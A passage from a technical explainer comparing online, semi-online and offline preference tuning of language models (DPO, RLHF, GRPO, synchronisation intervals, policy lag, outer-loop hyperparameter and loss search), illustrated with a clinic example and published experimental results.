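| DPO on another model's pairs | Fixed | Fixed, from the other model | Fixed | None | Offline |
| DPO on pairs sampled once from the starting model | Fixed | Fixed, from the starting model | Fixed | None | Offline |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | Fixed | Fresh | Fixed, used only to fit the reward model | Frozen | Online |
| DPO with an AI annotator | Fixed | Fresh | Fresh, from a frozen annotator | None | Online |
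| Iterated DPO with new human labels | Fixed, or new in each round | Fresh in each round | Fresh in each round, from people | None | Iterative or semi-online |
| GRPO | Fixed | Fresh, in groups | None, or fixed and used only to fit the reward model | Frozen, or replaced by an answer checker | Online |

Iterated DPO is the only method in the table that receives new human judgements after training begins. The other methods could also receive them. For example, the clinic could stop an RLHF run halfway, have nurses label some recent answers, and refit the reward model.

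### Online without new human judgement

Guo and colleagues call training online if the current model writes the responses and a preference function is available to judge them. The function can be a person, a reward model or another language model. By this definition, the third stage of RLHF is always online, even if no human labels have been collected for a year.

When the reward model is frozen, RLHF generates new text during training but does not collect new human feedback. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" can mislead readers into thinking it does both. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), a paper on tuning a model to write news content, describes RLHF as continuously generating new text and collecting human feedback during training.

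Calling RLHF with a frozen reward model online is also inconsistent with usage in the rest of reinforcement learning. Murphy classes practice on synthetic patients, modelled from old records, as offline. A reward model is likewise a model of human judgement fitted to old records, so by the same reasoning this kind of RLHF would be offline. However, a synthetic patient is only a guess at how a real one would react, whereas the language model itself writes the new responses during RLHF. This kind of RLHF is therefore most accurately described as online in its responses and offline in its human judgements.

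Without new human judgements, nothing corrects the reward model's mistakes. It was trained on responses in the original dataset but scores responses from a model that keeps changing. Tang and colleagues checked their preference model against the larger model that stood in for the raters, and its accuracy fell as the online run went on. If the clinic's reward model scores long, reassuring answers too highly, the learner will produce more of them and their scores will stay high. This is the lucky-record problem with the overestimate in the reward model. A program that checks maths answers is much less prone to it because it compares even an unusual solution with a known result.

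Fresh responses still tell the learner what the current model writes. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that DPO restrains the model only on responses like those in the dataset, while RLHF applies its KL penalty to whatever the model now produces. Suppose the dataset has two answers to a patient's question, A and B, and the label favours A. The starting model writes each of them almost half the time, and writes a third answer, C, once in a thousand. Now compare two possible policies:

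| | A | B | C | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Policy 2 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.8 |

The DPO loss on this pair is the same for both policies, because A is 1.5 times as likely as B in each. The loss doesn't depend on how often a policy gives answer C, which policy 2 gives half the time. In RLHF, about half of policy 2's samples would be answer C, and each would incur a large penalty without a nurse having to read it.

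### The synchronisation interval

Online training of a language model often uses two copies of the model. Training updates one copy, the learner, while the other generates the responses. The system periodically copies the learner's latest weights to the generating copy. Lanchantin and colleagues define the synchronisation interval s as the number of weight updates between these refreshes. At s = 1, every response is generated with the newest weights, and training is fully online. At s = ∞, the starting model generates all the responses before training begins, and training is offline. They call training at any interval in between semi-online.

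Suppose s is 100 and the learner is about to make update 250. The generating copy last received new weights after update 200, so the responses for update 250 come from the model as it was then. The learner's copy has had 249 updates, so these responses are 49 updates old. Responses for update 201 are fully up to date, and those for update 300 are 99 updates old, after which the generating copy receives new weights again.

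| s | Weights that write the responses for update 250 | Age in updates | Versions that write responses over 1,500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After update 249 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 5 | After update 245 | 4 | 300 |
| 10 | After update 240 | 9 | 150 |
| 100 | After update 200 | 49 | 15 |
| ∞ | The starting model | 249 | 1 |

The last column is similar to the count of deployments in Matsushima and colleagues' robot experiments. A larger s is easier to organise, because the generating copy can write all of an interval's responses in parallel. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, several semi-online settings performed about as well as fully online training.

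Iterated DPO is also semi-online, with s equal to the number of updates in one pass through the data. Lanchantin and colleagues use 1,000 prompts for instruction following, and one pass through them takes about 32 updates.

The interval s doesn't fully describe a training setup. Even when s = ∞, the responses come from the starting model, so no value of s covers DPO on pairs written by another model. The interval also doesn't indicate who labelled the responses or whether the reward model changed. DPO's reference model is another copy with its own update schedule. Lanchantin and colleagues keep it fixed in some runs and update it together with the generating copy in others.

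### Asynchronous training and policy lag

At s = 1, the learner waits while the generating copy produces a batch, and the generating copy waits while the learner trains on it. If generation and training each take a minute, each update takes two minutes. In asynchronous training, the generating copy produces the next batch while the learner trains on the current one, so each update takes about a minute.

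The responses now come from slightly old weights. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and Xhonneux, 2024) calls this "online but off-policy" RLHF. DQN, with its replay buffer, is also online but off-policy.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) defines policy lag as the age of the behaviour policy, measured in learner updates. A batch can be fresh, in that the learner has never used it, and also stale, in that older weights wrote it. Learners can partly correct for lag by weighting each token by

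$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\mu(a\mid h)}$$

where h is the text so far, a is the next token, and μ is now the version that wrote it. If that version gave the token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.25, the weight is 1.25. For a whole response, small changes multiply. A thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each give a combined ratio of about 2.7. GRPO therefore applies the ratios token by token and clips them, which limits the effect of large ones.

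According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), lag builds up because the learner may make several updates while the model is writing a long response, and more while the finished response waits in a pool. For example, if the model starts a response at version 40 and finishes it at version 43, and the learner uses it at version 45, the lag is 5 versions, 3 from writing and 2 from waiting. In controlled experiments that admitted only responses below a maximum lag, a higher maximum slowed early training.

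GRPO adds to the waiting because it compares responses within a group. In the experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), a finished response can't enter an update until the other seven in its group are done. The paper compares GRPO with methods that remove this wait. It counts a token as off-policy only if the weights that generated it were more than one version behind. Early in training, most tokens were off-policy under every method. The off-policy share stayed near the maximum for GRPO but fell substantially for LiSAO, which removes the wait. Under Guo and colleagues' stricter definition, tokens one version behind would also be off-policy.

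A small lag seems to do little harm to the quality of responses. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of responses with no lag were correct, against 55.6% of those one version behind, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Stale responses were typically 47% longer, and a long response is more likely to still be in progress when the weights change. These results don't show whether training on stale responses harms the learner.

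*GAC* (2026) tests that question with much staler data, using a method that adjusts the learner's gradients to cope with lag. Its s stands for staleness, so s = 0 is fully on-policy and corresponds to s = 1 in Lanchantin and colleagues' notation. At s = 16, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new method averaged 53.7% across seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for on-policy GRPO. Other methods for off-policy data scored 4 to 5 points lower. At s = 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed, while the new method remained stable.

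The number of updates is only a rough guide to how much the model has changed, because some updates change it more than others. *Stale but Stable* (2026) therefore distinguishes the lag that engineers set from the actual mismatch in token probabilities. The updates cause part of this mismatch. The rest arises because the software that writes responses and the software that trains the model can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the data may be only approximately on-policy even at s = 1.

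## How much online data improves preference tuning

Online preference tuning has beaten offline tuning in most controlled comparisons, but a model can get most of the benefit without fresh responses at every update. The clearest evidence comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several synchronisation intervals s and also with GRPO.

The offline runs used responses from the starting model. For each task, the same answer checker or reward model judged the responses in every run, so the labels did not put the offline runs at a disadvantage.

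### Results at different refresh intervals

The maths runs used competition problems from the NuminaMath collection, and each DPO pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions on three sets of test problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
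| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO added 6.3 points and online DPO added 11.3, so offline training achieved a little over half of the improvement. Refreshing the generating copy every 100 updates was enough to get the rest. The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the differences among the last four rows are too small to matter. On AMC23 they are 4 to 7 points, too large to distinguish the trained models from one another. These errors come from sampling 50 solutions to each problem and don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

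For instruction following, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model scored the responses. The researchers tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers. They used GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o as judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
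|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved between a quarter and just under half of online DPO's improvement, depending on the column. With a refresh every 10 updates, DPO achieved at least 94% of online DPO's improvement in three columns but only 67% in the last. The researchers didn't report a run with s = 100 for this task because they found that interval too unstable with their settings. How stale the responses can safely become therefore depends on the task.

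In the maths comparison, the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the generating copy, while the offline run kept it fixed. When the researchers kept the reference fixed in an online maths run, the model's responses became extremely short and its reward fell. Part of the maths gap might therefore come from the moving reference. In the instruction-following runs, the reference stayed fixed throughout, and the gap was even larger.

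Those runs have a different weakness because their reward model favours long answers. Responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. However, AlpacaEval's scores correct for length, and the researchers also accounted for length when choosing which version of each model to test.

The gains also didn't carry over to other tasks. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the model's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together avoided this drop, and the model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4o. There was no offline version of the chat-only test, so it isn't clear whether offline tuning would have lowered the maths score less.

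Fresh labels cost little when a program or a reward model supplies them, but a clinic that relies on nurses for labels can collect only a limited number. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared offline DPO with a method that splits the same annotation budget into two phases, so that people label some responses from a partly tuned model. On a dataset of helpful conversations, the win rate against human-written text rose from 82.2% to 89.1%. The method also keeps the model close to whichever version wrote the latest responses, so the extra phase may not account for the whole gain.

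### The gap at an equal distance from the starting model

An earlier comparison by Tang and colleagues controls for how far training moves the model. A high learning rate or a weak penalty may change the model a lot, so comparing only final scores would confuse the effects of these settings with those of online or offline data. They therefore plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model, using several checkpoints from each run.

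The main experiments used models with 770 million parameters on four datasets: one each for summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, and one of side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. The 11-billion-parameter model that had labelled the training pairs also judged the results, by comparing the trained models' responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline.

In both online and offline training, the win rate rose as the model moved away from its starting point, then fell as it moved further. The fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once someone optimises for it. At the same distance from the starting point, measured by KL divergence, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

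Tang and colleagues' design gave offline training many more chances to produce a good model. They pooled offline results from runs with three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, but used only one combination of settings for online training. However, the online settings came partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively for summarisation. KL divergence also doesn't account for computation, and online training needs more of it.

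The online and offline learners depended on the same original judgements, so it isn't obvious that online tuning should perform better. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the performance gap.

The researchers first tested whether data coverage explained the advantage of online training. An online learner trains on a wide range of responses because the model keeps changing. They shuffled the log of an online run and trained an offline learner on it, so it received the same responses and labels in a different order. On most datasets, it did little better than ordinary offline training, though on Chat Arena it came much closer to the online result. Heavier shuffling caused a large drop in performance, but slight shuffling did no harm. This fits the results of semi-online training, where responses a few updates old worked about as well as new ones.

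The offline data might also have been poor, so the researchers replaced them with pairs of responses written by a fully trained online model. The offline learner then improved only slightly on the starting model. It did better when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair. Similarly, a clinic's model might learn little from a comparison between two excellent answers by a specialist if it would never write anything like either of them.

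Poor ability to tell good responses from bad ones doesn't seem to explain why offline policies write worse responses. A policy trained on preference pairs can be used to rank two responses by comparing how much probability each has gained relative to the starting model. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but still wrote better responses. Among offline policies, ranking accuracy had little connection with response quality.

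The loss in the main experiments, which contrasts a preferred response with a rejected one, could have caused the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues therefore tried a loss that only imitates the preferred response. The gap remained except on Chat Arena, where offline training did about as well or slightly better. But with this loss, an offline learner trained on the shuffled online data roughly matched the online learner. The order of the data therefore matters much more for some losses than for others.

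Finally, increasing the policy's size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters slowly narrowed the gap between online and ordinary offline training but didn't close it. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank faster on two of the three datasets tested, so coverage may explain more of the difference in larger models.

### Where the probability goes

Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset fell during training, and that it fell most in the offline runs. This helps explain how a policy can learn to rank responses without learning to write good ones.

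The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the starting model writes each answer 10% of the time, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss falls. The 14 percentage points that the two answers lose together must go to answers that nobody compared.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found the same thing when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They suggest that the difference came from the data. The larger model's training responses came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the two responses in a pair were easier to tell apart.

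Moving probability to responses outside the dataset can help. Song and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, DPO can lower the probability of every response in the dataset while raising that of a better response outside it. This can happen if the features of the responses in the dataset contain enough information about what makes a response good. But an offline learner never samples from the current model, so it can't check whether the probability has moved to better responses or worse ones.

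### When the best answers are rare

Tajwar and colleagues argue that the value of fresh responses depends on how likely the starting model is to write a good one. To test this, they designed tasks in which the true reward depends only on a response's length. They trained the language model against a reward model fitted to preference pairs and tracked the true reward.

In the first task, shorter responses were always better, although the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. Each run collected a batch of responses and divided it into small groups for successive updates, so with a larger batch, more updates used responses written before the model's latest changes. Runs with smaller batches learned faster and reached shorter lengths.

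In the second task, the ideal length was the dataset average, which the starting model already produced often, and the age of the responses made almost no difference. In the third, shorter responses were again better, but the researchers made 95% of the responses in the preference data artificially short, so they looked unlike the model's own. This increased the advantage of fresh responses.

A second factor was what Tajwar and colleagues call a negative gradient, an update that directly lowers the probability of a bad response. DPO makes such updates, and so does GRPO when a response scores below its group's average, but training that only imitates preferred responses does not. In the two tasks where good responses were rare, DPO beat imitation even offline, and DPO with fresh responses did best. In the task where good responses were common, all the methods performed similarly.

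They explain this by the difference between mode-covering and mode-seeking methods. Suppose there are three good ways to answer a patient's question, and the model uses each of them 1% of the time. Imitation pushes up the probability of all three. A mode-seeking method can concentrate on one and so reach a high reward sooner. Sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of bad responses both encourage mode-seeking behavior.

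The length tasks are artificial, but the researchers got similar results for fresh responses with preference data from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following. In that test, they used a separate reward model in place of human judgement.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the gap. As the previous section's example with answers A, B and C showed, DPO's loss doesn't notice if the model starts giving an answer that is missing from the data, whereas RLHF penalises it. They express this through the largest factor by which a policy can raise the probability of any response:

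$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Let C_glo be the smallest C that works for every possible policy, and C_KL the smallest that works for every policy within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the starting model's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the one its policy implies. The shortfall from the best policy π* is then

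$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

J is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. C_KL is never larger than C_glo, so the guarantee for RLHF is at least as good as DPO's. If C_glo is infinite, a policy can fit the data as well as DPO requires and still have a J of negative infinity.

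The RLHF result requires the reward model's scores to stay between −R and R. The KL divergence of the trained policy is then at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which is quite loose. The best policy for such a reward model could make a response up to e²⁰ (almost 500 million) times as likely as before. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C_KL can be very large even when the divergence is limited.

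They also tested the idea with a method called HyPO. It trains on fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss, but applies an extra KL penalty to fresh responses from the current model. These responses need no labels, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model. On a summarisation task, with averages over three runs, the results were as follows:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
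| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fresh responses can therefore help even if nobody judges them. But HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, a standard online algorithm, and Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain all of online RLHF's gains. Tang and colleagues also found a gap between online and offline methods when they compared models at equal KL divergence, so better control of the divergence can't be the whole explanation.

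### Judging may be easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, starts by observing that sampling from a model can't create new information about what people prefer. All of that information is in the labels, and fitting a reward model to them can lose some of it but can't add any.

The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO produce the same policies. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions. Both methods must also find the exact optimum of their objectives, and the version of the proof with a reference model requires that the language model can represent the best-fitting policies.

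This result is compatible with Song and colleagues' because the two make different assumptions. Song and colleagues limit the scores of the reward model in RLHF but not the rewards implied by a DPO policy. Without that limit, an RLHF reward model could also give an enormous score to a response missing from the data, and RLHF would fail in the same way.

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* came close to the ideal conditions but still produced a gap between online and offline training. All runs used the DPO loss, and the reward model and the policy started from the same model. In the runs the paper calls online, a model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's summaries with human ones.

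| Training | Pythia 1.4B win rate | Pythia 2.8B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the existing pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, for twice as long | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on summaries sampled from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the existing pairs, then on summaries sampled from the resulting model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The run on summaries from the starting model used as many updates as ordinary DPO and no extra human labels, but its win rate was about 6 points higher for both model sizes. The paper's description suggests that the starting model wrote these summaries in a single round. If so, Lanchantin and colleagues would call the run offline, with s = ∞. The improvement would then come from switching to the model's own responses, labeled by a reward model, which Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs also used. Their 5-point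 gap on Math500 is therefore additional to any gain from that switch, but the two experiments are too different to add the gains together.

The paper's preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. If so, a learner needs fewer labels to fit a good reward model than to find a good policy directly. Once it has the reward model, it only has to consider policies that score best under that fairly simple model. The paper reports evidence against explanations based entirely on better regularisation, easier computation or a wider range of training data for the reward model, but doesn't claim to rule them out.

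Tang and colleagues' measurements offer some support. Their separate preference models reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at around 70% when used as classifiers. But a better judge alone can't explain Lanchantin and colleagues' results, because their offline and online runs used the same judge, which for maths was a program that needed no training. Their offline learner had accurate labels for the starting model's solutions and fell behind because it received none for the solutions the model wrote later.

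The gap therefore probably has more than one cause. A reward model can extract more from a set of labels than DPO does directly. Fresh responses let the reward model score what the language model currently writes, and they also make the KL penalty more effective.

### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

The equivalence proof also suggests how either approach could outperform the other when the proof's conditions don't hold. Suppose nurses prefer answers that give the correct dose, but the clinic's reward model is too limited to check doses and learns only that confident answers are usually preferred. RLHF would then train the language model to sound confident. DPO learns from the nurses' choices without the reward model, so it might still learn to give the correct dose.

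Now suppose the reward model can check doses, but the language model is too small to write the ideal answer. DPO would try to rank all the recorded pairs correctly, including pairs of answers the language model would never write. Online training would instead compare the answers it does write and make the better ones more common. Which method does better therefore depends on what the two models can represent as well as on the loss function.

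### When offline tuning is good enough

Offline DPO is much simpler to run. It doesn't generate or score responses during training, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 GPUs for generation alongside the 32 that trained the model. PPO also needs a reward model and usually a value network. A team that already has labelled pairs can start offline tuning immediately, and offline tuning alone produced substantial improvements in the experiments above.

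Offline training may be all a team needs if the starting model already writes good responses fairly often. In Tajwar and colleagues' average-length task, offline methods matched online ones, and even plain imitation worked well. A team can check how common good responses are before training by sampling some for each prompt and having people judge them. Online training will probably add little if good responses are common, but it can help more if they are rare.

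Online training can also fail for reasons other than errors in the reward model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online maths runs, the model's choice of words became much less varied, and their attempts to prevent this didn't reliably work. They saw no such loss in the offline run, but they could measure variety there only on the starting model's responses, so the trained model may have had the same problem.

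For many teams, the best choice will be somewhere between fully offline and fully online training. They can refresh the responses every few dozen updates, or collect human labels in two phases instead of one. They can also use each fresh response more than once. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' tests, PPO performed at least as well with eight updates on each batch as with one. A method that imitated the best responses did better with two updates than with one, but got worse with many more.

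All these experiments used models with at most 11 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They give good reason to expect some benefit from fresh responses, but its size could be quite different in a much larger model.

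## How an outer loop steers an offline learner

A team that has chosen an offline method and a dataset still has to pick the learning rate, the degree of caution and when to stop training. The dataset is often a poor guide to these choices, so many teams train several policies on the same data, run each one to score it, and use the scores to pick a policy or adjust the next training run. In this setup, an inner loop trains a policy offline, and an outer loop evaluates the policy and changes the settings.

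### The two levels in symbols

Let A be the offline learner, D its fixed dataset, and ζ the outer settings, meaning whatever the outer loop may change. The inner loop computes the weights

$$\theta(\zeta)=A(D;\zeta)$$

The outer loop looks for the settings that produce the best policy:

$$\max_\zeta F(\zeta),\qquad F(\zeta)=J\big(\pi_{\theta(\zeta)}\big)$$

J is the expected return, as before. Nobody can compute F exactly, so the outer loop freezes the weights, runs the policy for n episodes and averages their returns R₁ to Rₙ:

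$$\hat F(\zeta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i$$

A rule U then chooses the next settings from all the settings and scores so far:

$$\zeta_{k+1}=U\big((\zeta_1,\hat F_1),\dots,(\zeta_k,\hat F_k)\big)$$

U can be as simple as trying every value on a list and keeping the best. The learner A receives D and ζ but never the new episodes, which affect later training only through their average return.

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) describe their method as having an inner loop of offline preference optimisation and an outer loop that includes online evaluation. An outer loop can also be offline. In supervised learning, it usually scores models on a held-out dataset, and a clinic could score policies by importance sampling on old records.

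### One cycle at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's outer loop sets α, the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the learner close to the doctors' habits. Suppose also that all twelve visits in a year are alike and the same penalty applies at each. In the earlier example, the learner wrongly lowered the dose if α was below about 0.11 and chose correctly only between 0.11 and 0.25.

| Step | Data in a weight update | Data in a score |
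|---|---|---|
| 1. The outer loop sets α to 0.05 | None | None |
| 2. The learner trains a network | Ten years of old records | None |
| 3. The clinic freezes the weights and treats 200 new patients | None | The new patients' returns |
| 4. The clinic averages the returns and gets about 3 months in range | None | The same returns |
| 5. The outer loop changes α to 0.2 | None | None |
| 6. The learner trains a new network from scratch | The same old records | None |

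The second network keeps pressure in range for about 7.2 months. A third, trained with α = 0.4, keeps the dose the same and holds pressure in range for about 6 months, so the outer loop selects α = 0.2. With 200 patients in each trial, the standard error of each average is only about 0.12 months, so the clinic can easily tell these policies apart.

The outer loop uses only the three averages from the 600 trial patients to choose α. It couldn't have made that choice from the old records alone, so the trials influenced the final network even though they contributed no training examples.

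### Choosing a checkpoint

The simplest outer loop only sets when to stop training. It selects a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved partway through, so ζ is the number of updates. One training run produces all the candidates, and the only extra work is evaluating them. The choice can matter a lot, because more training can make an offline policy worse.

Lanchantin and colleagues selected checkpoints this way in their comparison of offline and online tuning. For offline DPO on instruction following, the procedure amounts to this:

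1. The learner trains on fixed pairs of the starting model's responses.
2. Checkpoints from the run write responses to 470 held-out prompts.
3. The reward model that chose the training pairs scores those responses, with an adjustment for length, and the researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

The responses from step 1 are used to update the weights, and those from step 2 are used only to compute a score. The researchers state this selection rule for their instruction-following runs in general, which would include the offline run. Offline DPO's 53.2% win rate on AlpacaEval therefore comes from a checkpoint that scored well on new responses the trained model itself wrote.

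The online runs had the same help, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. The researchers also removed any selection prompts that overlapped with AlpacaEval, which used a different model as its judge.

Adjusting for length gave the outer loop a slightly different goal from the inner loop. The reward model's bias toward long answers had also shaped the training pairs. Normalising the scores for length let the researchers choose a checkpoint that had exploited this bias less, without changing the training.

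### Hyperparameters and data weights

Hyperparameters are numbers that someone sets before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Testing a new value usually requires a new training run, so the number of runs grows quickly. Tang and colleagues varied three settings in their offline runs, which makes 18 combinations.

An outer loop can also change how much each record counts. If ℓ is the loss on a single record z_i, the learner minimises

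$$\sum_{i}w_i(\zeta)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

Suppose the clinic replaced its blood-pressure monitors five years ago, and the older readings are less accurate. The outer loop could try weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the older records and keep the weight whose policy does best with new patients. The dataset stays the same, although a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the older records.

Reweighting can't fix every problem. The clinic had only one record of a lowered dose, and the average of a single record is the same whatever positive weight it has. The outer loop could remove the lucky record but couldn't make it good evidence. It also couldn't easily learn a separate weight for each of thousands of records, because each trial returns only one noisy score.

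### A loss function learned on a simulated robot

The loss function can also be an outer setting, which gives the outer loop a much larger search space. Alfano and colleagues searched for losses that work well with flawed preference data. They trained a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk to walk without using one of its legs. The original walking policy achieved a return of about 1,700 on this task, while a policy trained specifically for it achieved 3,900.

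They used these two policies to generate 1,280 pairs of trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. A program labelled the better trajectory in each pair according to the true reward. In the clean dataset, each pair had one trajectory from each policy. In a mixed-quality dataset, every trajectory came from one of the two policies at random, so in about half the pairs both trajectories came from the same policy. In the noisy datasets, the researchers reversed some labels.

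The learner adapted the original policy using only these pairs. The most successful family of losses had the form

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(\tau_w,\tau_l)\sim D}\Big[\psi\big(\pi(\tau_w)\big)+\lambda\,G\Big(\chi\big(\pi(\tau_w)\big)-\chi\big(\pi(\tau_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where τ_w is the preferred trajectory and τ_l the rejected one. The first term rewards imitation of the preferred trajectory, and the second rewards making it more likely than the other. Small neural networks represented ψ, χ and G, with restrictions that ensured all three were increasing functions. The outer settings ζ were the weights of these networks. The family includes some existing losses, and a related version of it includes DPO.

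To improve ζ, the researchers used evolution strategies, a method that estimates a gradient from scores alone:

$$\nabla_\zeta F(\zeta)\approx\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\frac{u}{2\kappa}\Big(\hat F(\zeta+\kappa u)-\hat F(\zeta-\kappa u)\Big)\right]$$

Here u is a random direction and κ is the size of the step. Suppose ζ is a single number, u is 1 and κ is 0.03. If the loss with the higher ζ produces a policy with a return of 3,060 and the loss with the lower ζ produces one with a return of 3,000, the estimated slope is 60/0.06, or 1,000, so the outer loop raises ζ. Researchers could instead compute the gradient through every update of the training run, but this can take so much memory that they have to cut the calculation short, which biases the result.

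One round of the search went as follows:

1. The outer loop drew 128 random directions and made two altered losses from each, for a total of 256.
2. The learner trained a policy with each loss on the same preference pairs.
3. Each policy ran in the simulator for 100 trajectories with its weights frozen.
4. The outer loop averaged the true returns and used the 256 averages to update ζ.

Over 256 rounds, the search on this task trained 65,536 policies and generated about 6.6 million evaluation trajectories, compared with 2,560 trajectories in the training data. This is practical in a simulator, and the researchers ran all their experiments on four GPUs.

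The outer loop also had better feedback, because it measured the true reward while the learner had only preference labels, some of them wrong. A learner can't easily detect from its dataset that 30% of the labels are reversed. But if relying too heavily on the labels leads to poor policies, the outer loop will favour losses that rely on them less.

The table shows the average return over 25 trained policies. SimPO is a hand-designed loss that, unlike DPO, needs no reference model. The last three rows are losses from separate searches.

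| Loss | Clean data | Mixed quality | 10% of labels reversed | 30% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |
| Imitation only | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| Learned on mixed-quality data | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 2,681 |
| Learned with 10% reversed | 3,861 | 3,075 | 3,724 | 1,771 |
| Learned with 30% reversed | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

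For each learned loss, three of the four columns are datasets its search hadn't used. The loss learned with 30% of labels reversed had a higher average than every hand-designed loss on all four datasets, though its lead over SimPO on mixed-quality data was within the margin of error. The loss learned with 10% reversed did worse than plain imitation on the dataset with 30% reversed. In a more restricted search, with G fixed in advance, the loss learned on mixed-quality data scored 3,153 on that data but −3,967 on the dataset with 30% reversed.

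The hand-designed losses also benefited from an outer loop, because the researchers tuned their hyperparameters separately for each dataset and reported only the best results. The learned losses used the same hyperparameters on all four datasets.

### From the robot to language models

These tests changed the dataset but kept the robot and the task. Alfano and colleagues also tried the learned losses on language models, which is a much harder test. The losses from searches with G fixed were close to an existing loss, CPO, and performed about as well. The losses with a learned G, which had done best on the robot, performed poorly.

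The learned losses' shape may explain why. Most hand-designed losses push less once the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one, but the learned ones keep pushing, and may even push harder. Let d be the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. In a simplified version of the loss learned on mixed-quality data, the push on d is 1.7 when the two responses are equally likely and about 7.3 when d is 2. Alfano and colleagues suspect that this works on the robot because the dataset covers its task well. Language data are much sparser, so continuing to push in this way may lead to over-optimisation.

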